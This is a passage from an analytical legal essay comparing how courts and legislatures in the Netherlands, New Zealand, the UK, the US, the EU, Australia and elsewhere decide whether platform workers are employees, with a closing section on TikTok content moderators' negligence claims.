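But the newspaper hired its photographers on different terms, whereas Uber treats its two drivers identically. If employment depends on what the company does, the two drivers should have the same status. Classifying them differently also creates poor incentives. A driver who opens a second app because the first pays too little looks more like an entrepreneur, and may therefore lose the right to a minimum wage. And Uber cannot work out what it owes a driver without knowing about his other income.

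I think the principle survives these objections better than the January ruling does. Several of the facts the appeal court relied on don't distinguish one driver from another. In the Netherlands, anyone who contracts directly with Uber needs an operator's permit and a car, and they all have the same freedom over hours and rides. The risk of being unable to work is worse evidence. A driver bears that risk because he isn't treated as an employee, who would have sick pay, so counting it against him assumes he isn't one. Drivers do differ in whether they work for other platforms or private customers, and those facts deserve most of the weight.

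HeadFirst reports that FNV had expected the court to classify at least the drivers who work only for Uber as employees. The Hoge Raad had left room for a ruling on particular groups, but a union needs data on individual drivers to define those groups. The EU's Platform Work Directive should help, because its presumption of employment requires the platform to prove that a driver has other business.

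In June 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that people who work through Temper, an app that fills shifts at other companies, are agency staff, although they worked as freelancers on paper (Loyens & Loeff, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal Temper workers qualify as temporary agency workers*). Temper is appealing to the Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court, according to Drimble's *Klusplatform Temper gaat in cassatie* (2026).

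### Four drivers in New Zealand

Two months before the Amsterdam ruling, New Zealand's highest court unanimously dismissed Uber's appeal against a finding that four drivers were its employees whenever they were logged in to the app. Uber had argued in its *Appellants' submissions* (2025) that the drivers made their own business decisions about revenue and expenses. But the facts in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Rasier Operations BV v E Tū Incorporated* (2025) suggest that Uber left drivers little to decide. Uber's algorithm set the fare, which the driver learned only after the trip, and Uber kept 28% of it. Uber told drivers the direction and length of a trip in advance only if they ranked high enough in its rewards programme and accepted enough of their offers.

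New Zealand judges have to determine the "real nature of the relationship". Three of the five Supreme Court judges gave no weight to terms in Uber's take-it-or-leave-it contracts that disguised that relationship. According to the court's summary, they accepted the lower courts' finding that Uber closely controls every aspect of the service, including the route, and polices drivers' behaviour. They also agreed that there were some signs of independent business. But the drivers couldn't control the amount, quality or pay of their work, and they couldn't build goodwill, meaning the value of returning customers, because passengers had no effective way to choose the same driver again.

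The other two judges gave Uber's evidence more credit but reached the same result. They counted the parties' stated intention, the drivers' freedom to choose their hours and work for others, and the drivers' ownership of their cars against employment. They found that control, integration into Uber's operation and the lack of any realistic chance to develop a business through Uber outweighed these factors.

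The six drivers in the Amsterdam case had joined it because they wanted to be independent, while unions brought the New Zealand case for four drivers who wanted to be employees. The New Zealand judges asked whether a driver could build a business through his work for Uber. The Amsterdam judges had suggested a close variant of this approach in 2023, but the Hoge Raad rejected it. A driver with a good private clientele might therefore be self-employed in Amsterdam and an employee in Auckland, at least while carrying Uber's passengers.

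He would have to have sued in Auckland early enough, because Parliament then changed the law. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026* (2026), in force since 21 February, a "specified contractor" cannot be an employee. Somebody falls into this category if five conditions hold:

1. A written agreement describes him as an independent contractor or as not an employee.
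2. He may work for others, except while doing a job for the company.
3. He either has no obligation to work at set times or for a minimum period, or may subcontract the work.
4. The company may not end the arrangement because he declines extra work.
5. He had a reasonable opportunity to take independent advice before agreeing.

The Act also covers existing arrangements, unless someone had already started proceedings about the worker's status. *From rideshare to rights*, an article by the law firm Simpson Grierson, explains that the courts' older tests still apply if an arrangement doesn't meet one of the conditions.

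None of the five conditions concerns how closely the company directs the work or who sets the price, so the findings that decided the Uber case no longer matter for a driver who meets them all. The protection for refusals stops a company from ending the arrangement, but doesn't stop it from putting a driver who says no at the back of the queue or withholding a trip's direction from him.

### Sending somebody else

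The right to send a substitute is one of the alternatives in New Zealand's third condition. In British law it can decide a case alone. Employees and "workers" must both agree to do the work personally, and someone who may send anyone they like has promised only a result.

The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain wanted Deliveroo to bargain with it over food couriers in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. The Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on union recognition, refused in 2017 because the riders' contracts, which Deliveroo had introduced during the case, let them use substitutes. Few riders did so, since anyone who didn't want to work could stay offline, but the committee found the right genuine because some riders used it and Deliveroo neither policed nor punished the practice. The union then relied on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects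 trade unions. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the riders were not in an employment relationship for that purpose either, mainly because such a broad right to substitute was inconsistent with a duty to work personally.

It is logical to treat a right to send a substitute as a sign of self-employment, but this reasoning fits badly with software that assigns tasks. When a joiner sends a colleague to hang a door, the customer no longer gets the person he chose. A delivery app sends the same address, route and deadline to whoever is holding the phone. The company therefore gives up very little control over the work by allowing substitutes, yet it avoids the duties it would owe to workers. A rider who never sends a substitute loses a worker's rights because of a clause that doesn't affect how he works.

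Courts can limit this by checking whether the right to send a substitute is real. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a plumber who could pass his jobs only to others working for the same firm, Pimlico Plumbers, was still a worker. Account rules can also defeat a written right, as they did in the German microjobs case. Uber's Dutch terms forbid drivers to share an account. Deliveroo's clause is less open than it was, because since 2024, under government pressure, the company has checked whether substitutes may legally work in Britain. New Zealand's Act allows similar checks on legal requirements, relevant qualifications and criminal records.

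In an order of April 2020, the EU Court of Justice considered whether a British courier for the parcel company Yodel was a worker under the EU's working time rules. The courier delivered only for Yodel, but the contract allowed couriers to work for competitors, limit the number of parcels they took, and use substitutes, whom Yodel could reject if they lacked the necessary skills. Couriers used their own vehicles and could choose their route and the order of deliveries, between 7.30 in the morning and 9 at night. The Court held that someone with these freedoms is not a worker, provided that the independence is not fictitious and the courier is not subordinate to the company.

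Those two provisos leave much of the dispute to the national court. A tribunal can still find that a handheld device or a score deprives a courier of freedoms that the contract grants him. So the right to send a substitute weighs heavily under EU law but, unlike in Britain, doesn't normally settle the courier's status.

### The same streamers under two tests

In an American case from 2026, workers brought claims under both federal and New Jersey law on the same facts. Some of the adult performers who stream live to paying viewers on the website Streamate sued its operator, ICF Technology, for unpaid minimum wages. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, they alleged that the operator kept 65% of their tips. Their agreements called them independent contractors, but the court in *Tomasello v. ICF Technology* said such labels "carry zero legal weight", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Independent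 Contractor Agreements Are Not Enough* (2026).

On 29 May 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo ruled that the performers were contractors under federal law but employees under New Jersey law. The federal economic reality test is based on whether the worker depends on the business, and she decided that part of the case for the companies, as Bloomberg Law's *Streamate Performers Are Employees Under NJ Law, Court Says* (2026) reports. New Jersey's ABC test presumes employment.

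The difference came from part B of the test, not from control. MBO Partners' *Independent Contractor Misclassification and Compliance News June 2026* (2026), a contractor-management company's newsletter, explains that the operator proved part A, that the performers were free from its control, but failed on part B. In New Jersey a company can satisfy part B by showing either that the work lies outside its usual business or that it takes place away from all the company's places of business. Streamate sells live performances, so the operator could not show the first. The second looks more promising for people who broadcast over the internet, but the judge rejected it too, presumably because she regarded the website as a place of business.

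A court that looked only at control would have ruled against the performers under both laws. An ABC test covers them because it requires more for independence than freedom from orders. It may also cover an accountant who takes on overflow work from an accountancy firm, even if she has thirty other clients.

### California's exception and the federal rule

California's version of part B is stricter because a company can't satisfy it by pointing to where the work takes place. The state's Supreme Court adopted the ABC test in 2018 in a case about Dynamex, a courier company whose drivers used their own vehicles and could work for competitors. The legislature put the test into a statute that took effect in 2020, and that August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. The companies paid for a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which voters approved that November.

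Under Proposition 22, app-based drivers are independent contractors if the platform does not set their hours, require them to accept particular requests to keep their access, stop them working for rival apps except during a job, or bar them from other lawful work. In return, the platform must guarantee 120% of the local minimum wage for "engaged time", plus an allowance per mile, and contribute to health insurance for those who drive enough. Engaged time runs from accepting a job to completing it, so the guarantee doesn't cover time spent waiting for a request, which the UK Supreme Court counted as work for Uber's London drivers. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024.

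Like New Zealand's conditions, these protect a driver's freedom not to work but barely cover what happens once he accepts work. They also don't require evidence that he has a business. He can be a contractor with no clients of his own, no influence over the fare, and no investment beyond the car.

The Labor Department's 2024 rule on federal wage law listed six factors, none with a fixed weight, and treated supervision by technological means as relevant to control. It did not count the cost of tools for a particular job, or costs that a company imposes on a worker, as entrepreneurial investment. Under the rule, the car would have counted for much less than it did in Amsterdam. In May 2025 the department told its investigators to stop applying the rule, which remained in effect for private lawsuits.

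Early in 2026 the US Department of Labor proposed replacing its 2024 rule on independent contractors with something close to its 2021 rule, which gave most weight to control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The 2021 rule also gave actual practice more weight than what a contract allows. A company could then benefit less from a substitution clause that nobody uses, and have less to fear from a power to supervise that it never exercises. Companies that assign tasks through software seldom leave that power unused, because an app that can track and score every job normally does so. The department's view does not bind the courts, which can go on weighing the factors as their own precedents require.

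## Proving control when the workings of the software are hidden

A person who brings a claim normally has to prove the facts behind it. Suppose a courier declines three orders on a Friday evening and receives fewer offers the following week. The company may have penalised her, but customers may also have ordered less, or more couriers may have logged in. She loses if she can't show that she was penalised, yet she sees only what appears on her own phone. The company holds the rule that produced the offers, the log of her refusals, and the offers it sent to other couriers.

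In several decided cases, workers could see the penalties. The delivery company Take Eat Easy told its couriers about the strikes it gave them, and Uber's drivers in London knew when the app had locked them out. But if a company lowers a courier's ranking without telling her, she has no evidence of the penalty to show a judge.

In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on Deliveroo's Italian software, whose workings were partly hidden. The software rated riders on how reliably they turned up and how often they worked at busy times, and riders with better ratings could book shifts earlier. Unions complained that missing a booked shift lowered a rider's rating whatever the reason. The court held that Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised people who were sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Deliveroo never explained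 exactly how the software calculated the ratings, but the unions didn't need that explanation to win. Under discrimination law, once they had shown facts suggesting unequal treatment, the company had to disprove it.

### How the EU's presumption works

Most EU countries had no similar rule for deciding whether a platform's workers are employees. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires them to create one. A case under it runs as follows:

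1. The company has to be a "digital labour platform". It provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or to make decisions about them.
2. The court looks mainly at how the work happens in practice, including the use of automated systems, whatever the contract calls the relationship.
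3. If it finds "facts indicating direction and control", as national law and practice understand them, it presumes that the worker is an employee.
4. The platform can rebut the presumption by proving that the relationship is not employment under the national definition.

A website that only lists plumbers falls outside the definition of a platform, and a steelworks whose computers direct crane drivers probably does too. The boundary is less clear for parcel companies. A company like DHL takes orders online, relies on people to deliver them and tracks those people with software, so on a literal reading it could also be a platform.

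Control can take forms other than orders. The recitals, which set out the reasons for the Directive, mention punishment and "other forms of adverse treatment or pressure". That wording fits a courier who loses her best shifts because of her score, and it should help with incentives, which the older definitions handle badly. But recitals only guide interpretation, and what counts as control still depends on national law.

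The platform has to prove its case at the last stage because, according to the recitals, it has a complete overview of the relevant facts, in particular its algorithms. This reasoning is sound for control, since a delivery company that says refusals have no consequences can produce its logs and show that couriers who refuse often get the same offers as everybody else. It is weaker where national law also considers the worker's own business, as Dutch law does. Uber has no access to a driver's tax return or his earnings on a rival app, so it may fail to prove that he is independent even when he is.

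The Directive also lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information if the court can protect it. This power may be more useful than the presumption in close cases, because a judge who has seen the ranking rule can assess it directly.

The presumption covers only work from 2 December 2026 onwards, even for people who started earlier. It also doesn't apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a member state extends it. A courier could therefore benefit from it when she claims holiday pay, while the authority that collects social insurance contributions would still have to prove her status the ordinary way. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities want about €450 million in social insurance contributions and fines from Glovo.

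### Riders who work through an intermediary

Many riders have a contract with a fleet company and none with the platform, as in German subcontracted delivery. The presumption concerns the relationship between a platform and the person who works through it, so it doesn't obviously make these riders the platform's employees. The Directive's separate rule on equal protection does cover them, even at the end of a chain of subcontractors, but member states decide how to provide that protection. If a court finds that an employment relationship exists, national law must make clear which company has the employer's duties.

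Platforms have to tell the authorities which intermediaries they use, so an inspector can find the fleet company. A platform keeps its duties on automated systems even if another company runs the software.

### Why the common list disappeared

The European Commission's 2021 proposal did say which facts would trigger the presumption. A worker needed two of these five:

- the platform sets the pay, or a ceiling on it
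- it has binding rules on appearance, on conduct towards customers or on how to do the work
- it supervises the work or checks its quality, including electronically
- it restricts, also through sanctions, the freedom to choose hours, refuse tasks or use substitutes
- it restricts the worker's chances of building up a clientele or working for others

The governments in the Council wanted to presume employment if three out of seven facts were established. The European Parliament wanted to presume it for everyone who works through a platform, without conditions.

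According to European Sources Online, member states' representatives refused to endorse one compromise on 22 December 2023 and another on 16 February 2024. EUobserver reports that France led the opposition, joined by Germany, Estonia and Greece, mainly because of the presumption. Belgium, which was chairing the Council, had tried to save the law by dropping the common criteria and leaving the criteria to national authorities. That won over Greece and Estonia, and on 11 March 2024 the representatives approved the text they had rejected in February.

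*Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, explains what is wrong with the directive's presumption. A presumption is useful when it lets somebody prove an easy fact instead of a difficult one. For example, tenants may only have to show that damp appeared during the lease, leaving the landlord to show that they caused it. A courier who can already prove that the company directs and controls her has proved nearly everything an employment court asks for, so the presumption adds little. The post also warns that platforms for purely online work could favour people who live in countries with weak presumptions.

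The objection about proof also applies to the Commission's list, as the post concedes. A worker who could show that the platform fixed her pay and punished refusals would often have won without any presumption. Europe mainly lost uniformity when it dropped the list. The better remedies are to make the facts that trigger the presumption much easier to prove than employment itself, or to require no such facts, as the Parliament wanted.

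Some countries' existing presumptions show how much the choice of facts matters. Wolters Kluwer describes these:

| Country | What the worker has to show |
|---|---|
| Belgium | Three of eight signs of dependence on the platform, or two of the last five |
| Portugal | Two of six signs |
| Spain | A delivery platform organises, directs and controls the work |
| Netherlands | Work for the same party over three months in a row, weekly or for at least 20 hours a month |
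| Greece | Personal work, wholly or mostly for one employer, for nine months in a row |

A Dutch or Greek courier could prove the required facts with bank statements and a calendar, without knowing anything about the software. But these facts show how regular the work is, and a window cleaner with a weekly round can work regularly too. He would then have to rely on his own evidence, or the other side's, to show that he runs a business. Wolters Kluwer suggests keeping a presumption based on regular work and adding one based on control, so that a worker can use whichever is easier to satisfy.

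### After the deadline

Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four member states missed the Directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. Unions warn that some of the late states plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. He adds that Malta and Cyprus already have laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have adopted parts of the Directive.

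Slovakia's law dates from September (Teraz.sk, *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia*, 2026). Lithuania's parliament approved its changes one day before the deadline, by 93 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (parliamentary release in ELTA, *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*). They take effect only in January (15min, *Nuo sausio*).

Estonia shows how a law can define the facts that trigger a presumption. While the government was preparing the bill, Johann Vootele Mäevere, an adviser at the economics ministry, gave examples in *Bolt*, a report by the public broadcaster ERR: the worker can't set his own pay, or the platform assigns tasks, supervises him or imposes sanctions. The platform must then prove that he is an independent service provider. A courier can prove most of these facts from her phone, since the app shows the fixed fee, the assigned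 order and the warning. As Mäevere described it, the Estonian presumption is easier to trigger than the Commission's, which required two facts from a list.

ERR's *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped* reports the delivery company's complaint that the draft seemed to presume an employment contract whenever platform work is paid. Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*, quotes the minister, Erkki Keldo, saying that the aim is not to force anyone to become an employee and that Estonia is adopting the Directive in its minimal form. A worker who thinks his conditions resemble employment can ask for a matching contract and, if the platform refuses, go to a labour dispute committee or a court. The ministry didn't expect much change to the business models of Wolt and Bolt. Even an easily triggered presumption has little effect if hardly any workers invoke it, and Mäevere pointed out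 that workers would first have to want such contracts.

Finland's draft law has a similar problem. Demokraatti's *Wolttikuskien oikeusturvaa parantava laki lausunnoille* (2026) reports that facts showing direction or supervision would be enough for the presumption to apply, which looks easier to satisfy than "direction and control". But only public authorities would apply the presumption, and it would not bind platforms directly. Two union confederations, STTK and SAK, consider the protection inadequate.

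The Directive is meant to reduce dependence on individual lawsuits. If an authority thinks a platform may have misclassified someone, it must start appropriate proceedings itself. Unions can take part in cases on workers' behalf, and states must protect complainants from being dismissed or having their accounts blocked.

None of this helps much in countries that are late in transposing the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law by 1 December. A directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin can't rely on the presumption directly against a private platform. Her judge must interpret German law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, and she might claim damages from the state for the delay. In Greece, a 2021 law presumes that platform workers are self-employed if their contracts give them certain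 freedoms. Wolters Kluwer argues that this law becomes unenforceable once the deadline passes, which is probably too optimistic for the same reason. The law does conflict with the Directive, but a Greek judge hearing a dispute between a rider and a company may not be able to simply set it aside.

The Commission urged governments on deadline day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take governments to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting a whistle-blower directive late.

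### The Belgian Deliveroo case

Belgium's list of eight signs took effect in January 2023, after the events in the country's main platform dispute, which concerned Deliveroo's couriers. A Brussels tribunal held in December 2021 that the couriers were not employees, but in December 2023 the Brussels labour court held on appeal that they were.

Only the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court for such disputes, could overturn that judgment, and only on points of law. As of early December 2026, it appears to have published no ruling in the Deliveroo case. Until it does, the 2023 judgment remains the leading Belgian decision on couriers.

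### Rights that don't depend on status

Workers who can't yet prove that they are employees most need information about how the software works, so giving it only to employees would be perverse. The Directive avoids this by basing its rules on automated systems largely on data protection law, which also covers self-employed people.

A platform must tell every worker by the first working day which automated systems it uses. It must explain what they monitor, which kinds of decisions they make or support, and the main parameters and their relative importance, including how the worker's own behaviour affects the results. It must also give its grounds for closing accounts or refusing payment. A courier who receives a proper answer will learn whether declining orders lowers her ranking and, if it does, the answer is evidence of a sanction.

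Platforms are banned outright from processing information about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while she is neither working nor offering to work, or trying to predict whether she will join a union.

Only a human may suspend a worker, close her account or make an equally harmful decision about her. She can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person with the authority to deal with it. For the most serious decisions, she must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If a decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

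The rights to an explanation and a review don't apply to "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries, meaning people who offer goods or services to consumers through an intermediary in a business capacity. That regulation has its own rules on complaints. A self-employed designer who sells to consumers through a website may well be a business user. An Uber driver probably isn't, because the regulation covers only information society services, and in 2017 the European Court of Justice held that Uber's service was transport. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions has no exception for business users.

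Only employees are owed health and safety duties and have the right to be consulted. A courier whose app sets dangerous deadlines therefore still has to establish that she is an employee before she can rely on the Directive's ban on systems that put undue pressure on workers.

### What drivers learned from their data in Amsterdam

Drivers had already used general data protection law in this way. James Farrar, one of the two claimants in *Uber v Aslam*, founded Worker Info Exchange, which supported mostly British drivers in claims against Uber and Ola, a rival ride company. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because both companies handled their European drivers' data through Dutch subsidiaries.

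They relied on two provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. The companies could therefore avoid much of the disclosure if a human had really made the decision.

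On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in drivers' favour in three cases. In the first, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown this review was more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as automated, and the drivers were entitled to know the reasoning behind them.

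The other two cases were about the daily running of the apps. The court treated automated ride allocation and variable pricing as decisions that significantly affect drivers, and ordered the companies to explain them. Ola also had to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles its software used when distributing work. Both companies argued that this information was a trade secret. The judges thought this didn't justify withholding the main factors and how they affected a driver, which the companies could disclose without publishing the source code.

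The court also rejected the companies' argument that the drivers were abusing their data rights to collect material for other disputes. This part of the ruling matters most for proof, because it lets a driver request his data even if he wants to use them against the company.

In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber still hadn't properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The EU Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, when it ruled in a case about an automated credit check that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, which personal data it used and how. Giving the person a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In August 2026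 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

None of the 2023 rulings decided whether the drivers were employees, but they help indirectly with that question. If Ola's software gave a driver fewer rides because of a score, Ola was managing him through the score, and he could use the explanation as evidence before an employment tribunal.

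Data access is also an incomplete way to prove control. A driver receives data about himself, but showing that refusals lead to worse rides usually means comparing drivers who refuse with drivers who don't. Drivers can pool their files, but they need organisation and someone who can do the statistics. Under the GDPR, a company can also argue that a human took the decision. The Directive addresses both problems by covering decisions that software merely supports and by letting employees' representatives demand detailed information about all the relevant systems.

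### Australia and the written contract

If control is judged only by the written contract, nobody needs to know how the software works. Australia took this approach for two and a half years. In *Personnel Contracting* (2022), the High Court, the country's highest court, considered the case of Daniel McCourt, a British backpacker. A labour-hire company sent him to building sites in Perth, where the builder's supervisors told him what to do. His contract called him a self-employed contractor.

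Most of the judges held that where the parties have put their whole agreement in writing, and nobody claims that it is a sham or has since changed, the court should examine the rights and duties in it. The parties' later behaviour doesn't matter, and neither does the label they gave the relationship, since a label is neither a right nor a duty. McCourt won because the contract obliged him to work as the company or its client directed, and the company's business was supplying builders with workers under that obligation.

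The approach can also work against people whose contracts give the company fewer rights of control, and a company that writes the contract can leave those rights out. Diego Franco delivered food for Deliveroo in Sydney until it closed his account in 2020 for slow deliveries. In 2021 a member of the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, decided that he was an employee and had been unfairly dismissed. A full bench overturned that decision in August 2022, and Franco received nothing. The bench thought that in reality Deliveroo had some control over his work and that he had made little investment of his own, but after *Personnel Contracting* it had to disregard those facts.

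In *Uber v Aslam*, Lord Leggatt had refused to start from the written terms because the company wrote them. The High Court's contract-based approach is cheap and lets both sides know from the first day where they stand. But it works badly for software, because a company can change a ranking rule overnight without touching the contract, and that rule may affect a courier's day far more than any clause.

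Australia's Parliament reversed the approach for most purposes. Since 26 August 2024, section 15AA of the Fair Work Act has required courts to look for the "real substance, practical reality and true nature" of the relationship, including how the parties carry out the contract. High earners can opt out. A courier like Franco can now rely on what the app did to him, but he has to prove it, because Parliament did not add a presumption of employment.

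The same reform gave platform workers some protection without requiring them to prove that they are employees. The Commission can set minimum standards for "employee-like" workers, and since February 2025 those who have worked regularly for a platform for at least six months can challenge an unfair deactivation. This right may help someone in Franco's position more than the new definition, since he mainly wanted his account back.

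### The ILO's new convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it as a worldwide minimum. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally come into force a year after the second ratification, so couriers cannot rely on it yet.

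The ILO addressed the problem of proof earlier, in its non-binding Employment Relationship Recommendation of 2006. It advises states to let the facts of the work prevail over the contract, a principle that the European Union cites as a model for its own rule. It also suggests presuming employment when one or more indicators are present, such as working under another's instructions, doing the work personally, or depending on it for most of one's income. A courier can prove the last two without seeing the company's software.

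## Quality standards or control: the content moderation cases

Social media companies rely on people called content moderators to review reported posts and remove those that break the rules. Foxglove (2023), a British non-profit that supports moderators' lawsuits, says companies outsource most of this work. The outsourcing firm recruits the moderators, pays them and gives them a desk. The social media company supplies the software that shows them the posts, writes the rules they apply, and sets targets for speed and accuracy.

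A moderator usually knows her targets, so she can prove what the software requires more easily than a courier who no longer receives offers. The dispute is over whether the targets amount to control. The social media company can argue that they are quality standards, which any customer may set. The moderator can reply that a company controls her work if it decides what she watches, how fast, and when she may look away.

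Reece Young and Ashley Velez reviewed videos for TikTok, Young for Atrium Staffing Services in Tennessee and Velez for Telus International in Nevada. *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2023), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out their allegations. They said that watching hours of violence against children and other extreme material had injured them psychologically. TikTok made them use its own review program, TCS. Some moderators had to review thousands of videos a day, with a required accuracy of up to 95%. The program recorded breaks of even a couple of minutes, which then counted in their evaluations. Young and Velez sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, for negligence, so they didn't have to show that TikTok was their employer.

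### Why a hirer usually isn't liable

If the owner of an office block hires a window-cleaning firm and a cleaner falls, the owner normally owes the cleaner nothing. Californian courts call this the Privette doctrine, after a 1993 case. They first based it on workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees regardless of fault and in return protects their employer from lawsuits. They thought it unfair to let the cleaner get around that bargain by suing his employer's customer.

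More recently, the California Supreme Court has relied mainly on delegation. The hirer hands over the job and the responsibility for doing it safely, because the contractor decides how its people work and usually knows the dangers better. A window-cleaning firm, for example, chooses the ladders and trains the cleaners, so it can prevent falls that the building's owner mostly can't.

The exception for retained control follows from the same reason, since an owner who keeps control over part of the work hasn't delegated that part. In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm* (2021) the state's Supreme Court divided the exception into three elements, all of which an injured worker must prove:

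1. The hirer retains control, by limiting the contractor's freedom to do the work in its own way.
2. The hirer actually exercises that control.
3. The hirer's conduct "affirmatively contributes" to the injury, meaning that it is a cause in its own right, outside the contractor's role.

The second element makes this test stricter than the common-law test for employment, where an unused right to control is enough.

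The owner may inspect the windows, stop the work, suggest another method or ask for changes without becoming liable. This holds even if he is responsible for a danger, such as a fragile glass roof below the windows, as long as the firm can deal with it as it sees fit. But if he insists that the cleaners use his hoist and forbids the firm to touch the brakes, he can't say that he left safety to the firm when the brakes fail.

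### Two orders by the same judge

Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the moderators' first complaint in October 2022 in a short order, *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2022). He wrote that the complaint did "not even come close" to alleging retained control. TikTok set quotas, watched the moderators' work and provided their software, but he treated this as supervising results, which a hirer may do. The complaint also didn't allege that TikTok stopped Atrium or Telus from protecting their own staff. He found its allegation that the two firms did "little more than issue paychecks" too vague.

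The 2022 order's treatment of quotas as "results" was defensible. A publisher that sends manuscripts to a proofreading firm may ask for a certain number of pages a week and complain about missed errors. But it doesn't normally record how long each proofreader spends away from her desk, which concerns how she works as much as what she produces. In the Bosch case, the Madrid judges held that a client may not monitor individuals this way. The 2022 order also put such monitoring under "results", without discussing how it differs from setting quotas.

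The judge gave the moderators 21 days to amend their complaint, and in May 2023 he let the negligence claim go ahead. Much of the arrangement they described was the same, but he saw it differently:

| Allegation | October 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas and accuracy targets | Supervision of results | A "closer question", but they counted in context |
| TikTok's software | A tool that TikTok supplied, with no alleged defect | Apparently under TikTok's exclusive control, and lacking safeguards |
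| Sorting of videos | No defect alleged | So inaccurate that moderators got no rest from graphic videos |
| The outsourcing firms' freedom | No allegation that TikTok limited it | They couldn't change how videos appeared or how TikTok sorted them |

The new complaint succeeded mainly because it named safety measures that the software lacked. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, recommends that programs for reviewing disturbing material blur or shrink the images, change their colour or mute the sound. An industry group to which TikTok belongs advises employers to limit such work to four hours in a row and to keep child abuse images out of the last hour of the working day.

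TikTok's program appeared to let moderators follow that second piece of advice. It sorted videos into queues, some of which were supposed to contain nothing graphic, so a moderator could switch to an easier queue for a while. Young and Velez alleged that graphic videos often turned up in those queues anyway, and that TikTok had promised moderators they could opt out of child abuse material. Under Californian law, a hirer who promises a safety measure and then negligently fails to provide it is liable for the resulting injury, so the promise gave them a further argument.

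TikTok replied that failing to add a precaution isn't an affirmative contribution. The judge rejected this because *Sandoval* expressly includes taking reasonable precautions in the hirer's duty. The outsourcing firms could offer counselling, and did offer a little, but he thought a hirer couldn't block obvious safety measures and then escape liability because the contractor could treat the harm afterwards. Some treatment is nearly always possible, so the exception would otherwise almost never apply.

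### How the quotas gained weight

A claim based on the quotas alone might still have failed. The judge acknowledged the argument that an outsourcing firm has its own duty to assess whether its staff can work safely at a given speed, and should object if they can't. He counted the quotas anyway because TikTok imposed them through software over which it already had a duty of care, and because they interfered with the moderators' use of the therapy their employers offered.

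The reason about therapy is stronger because it describes something the firms tried to do but TikTok's targets hindered. The reason about software needs more explanation than the order gives, because setting a target through software rather than by email doesn't by itself make it control. The first complaint had already alleged that TikTok imposed the quotas through its program, and that allegation hadn't helped the plaintiffs.

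Software can also apply the target to each person. Suppose a firm owes TikTok 100,000 reviews a day. If the firm can let a distressed moderator work slowly and ask her colleagues to make up the difference, the quota is a term of the contract between two companies. But if TikTok's program measures each moderator against the target and records each pause, the firm can't do this without her getting a bad evaluation, and TikTok is setting the pace of individual people. The allegations about breaks suggest the second arrangement, though nobody established how much the firms could adjust.

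The judge also accepted that, on the new allegations, TikTok might have supplied unsafe equipment, a separate exception to the Privette doctrine. He saw no reason to treat unsafe software differently from other unsafe equipment. He rejected TikTok's argument that the exceptions cover only physical injuries, partly because the current Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, no longer limits retained control to physical harm.

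### The part of the work that only the hirer can change

The judge suggested asking whether the outsourcing firms could have made the missing changes themselves. Atrium could hire a counsellor, but it couldn't mute a video. A hirer can't delegate responsibility for something it doesn't let the contractor change, so it remains responsible for the parts of the work that only it can change.

Under this principle, TikTok would be liable only for avoidable harm from how its program shows and sorts reported videos and times the work. It wouldn't be liable simply because the videos are disturbing, since someone has to watch them and a moderation firm knows that when it takes the contract. A court would also have to find that TikTok had been careless and that its carelessness contributed to the injury.

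Responsibility can also shift from TikTok to the firms. If TikTok let each firm choose whether to blur and mute videos by default, a firm that turned this protection off would be responsible for that choice. But if moderators can't meet TikTok's quota while the videos are blurred, the firm has little real choice, and TikTok should remain responsible for the combined effect of the quota and the setting.

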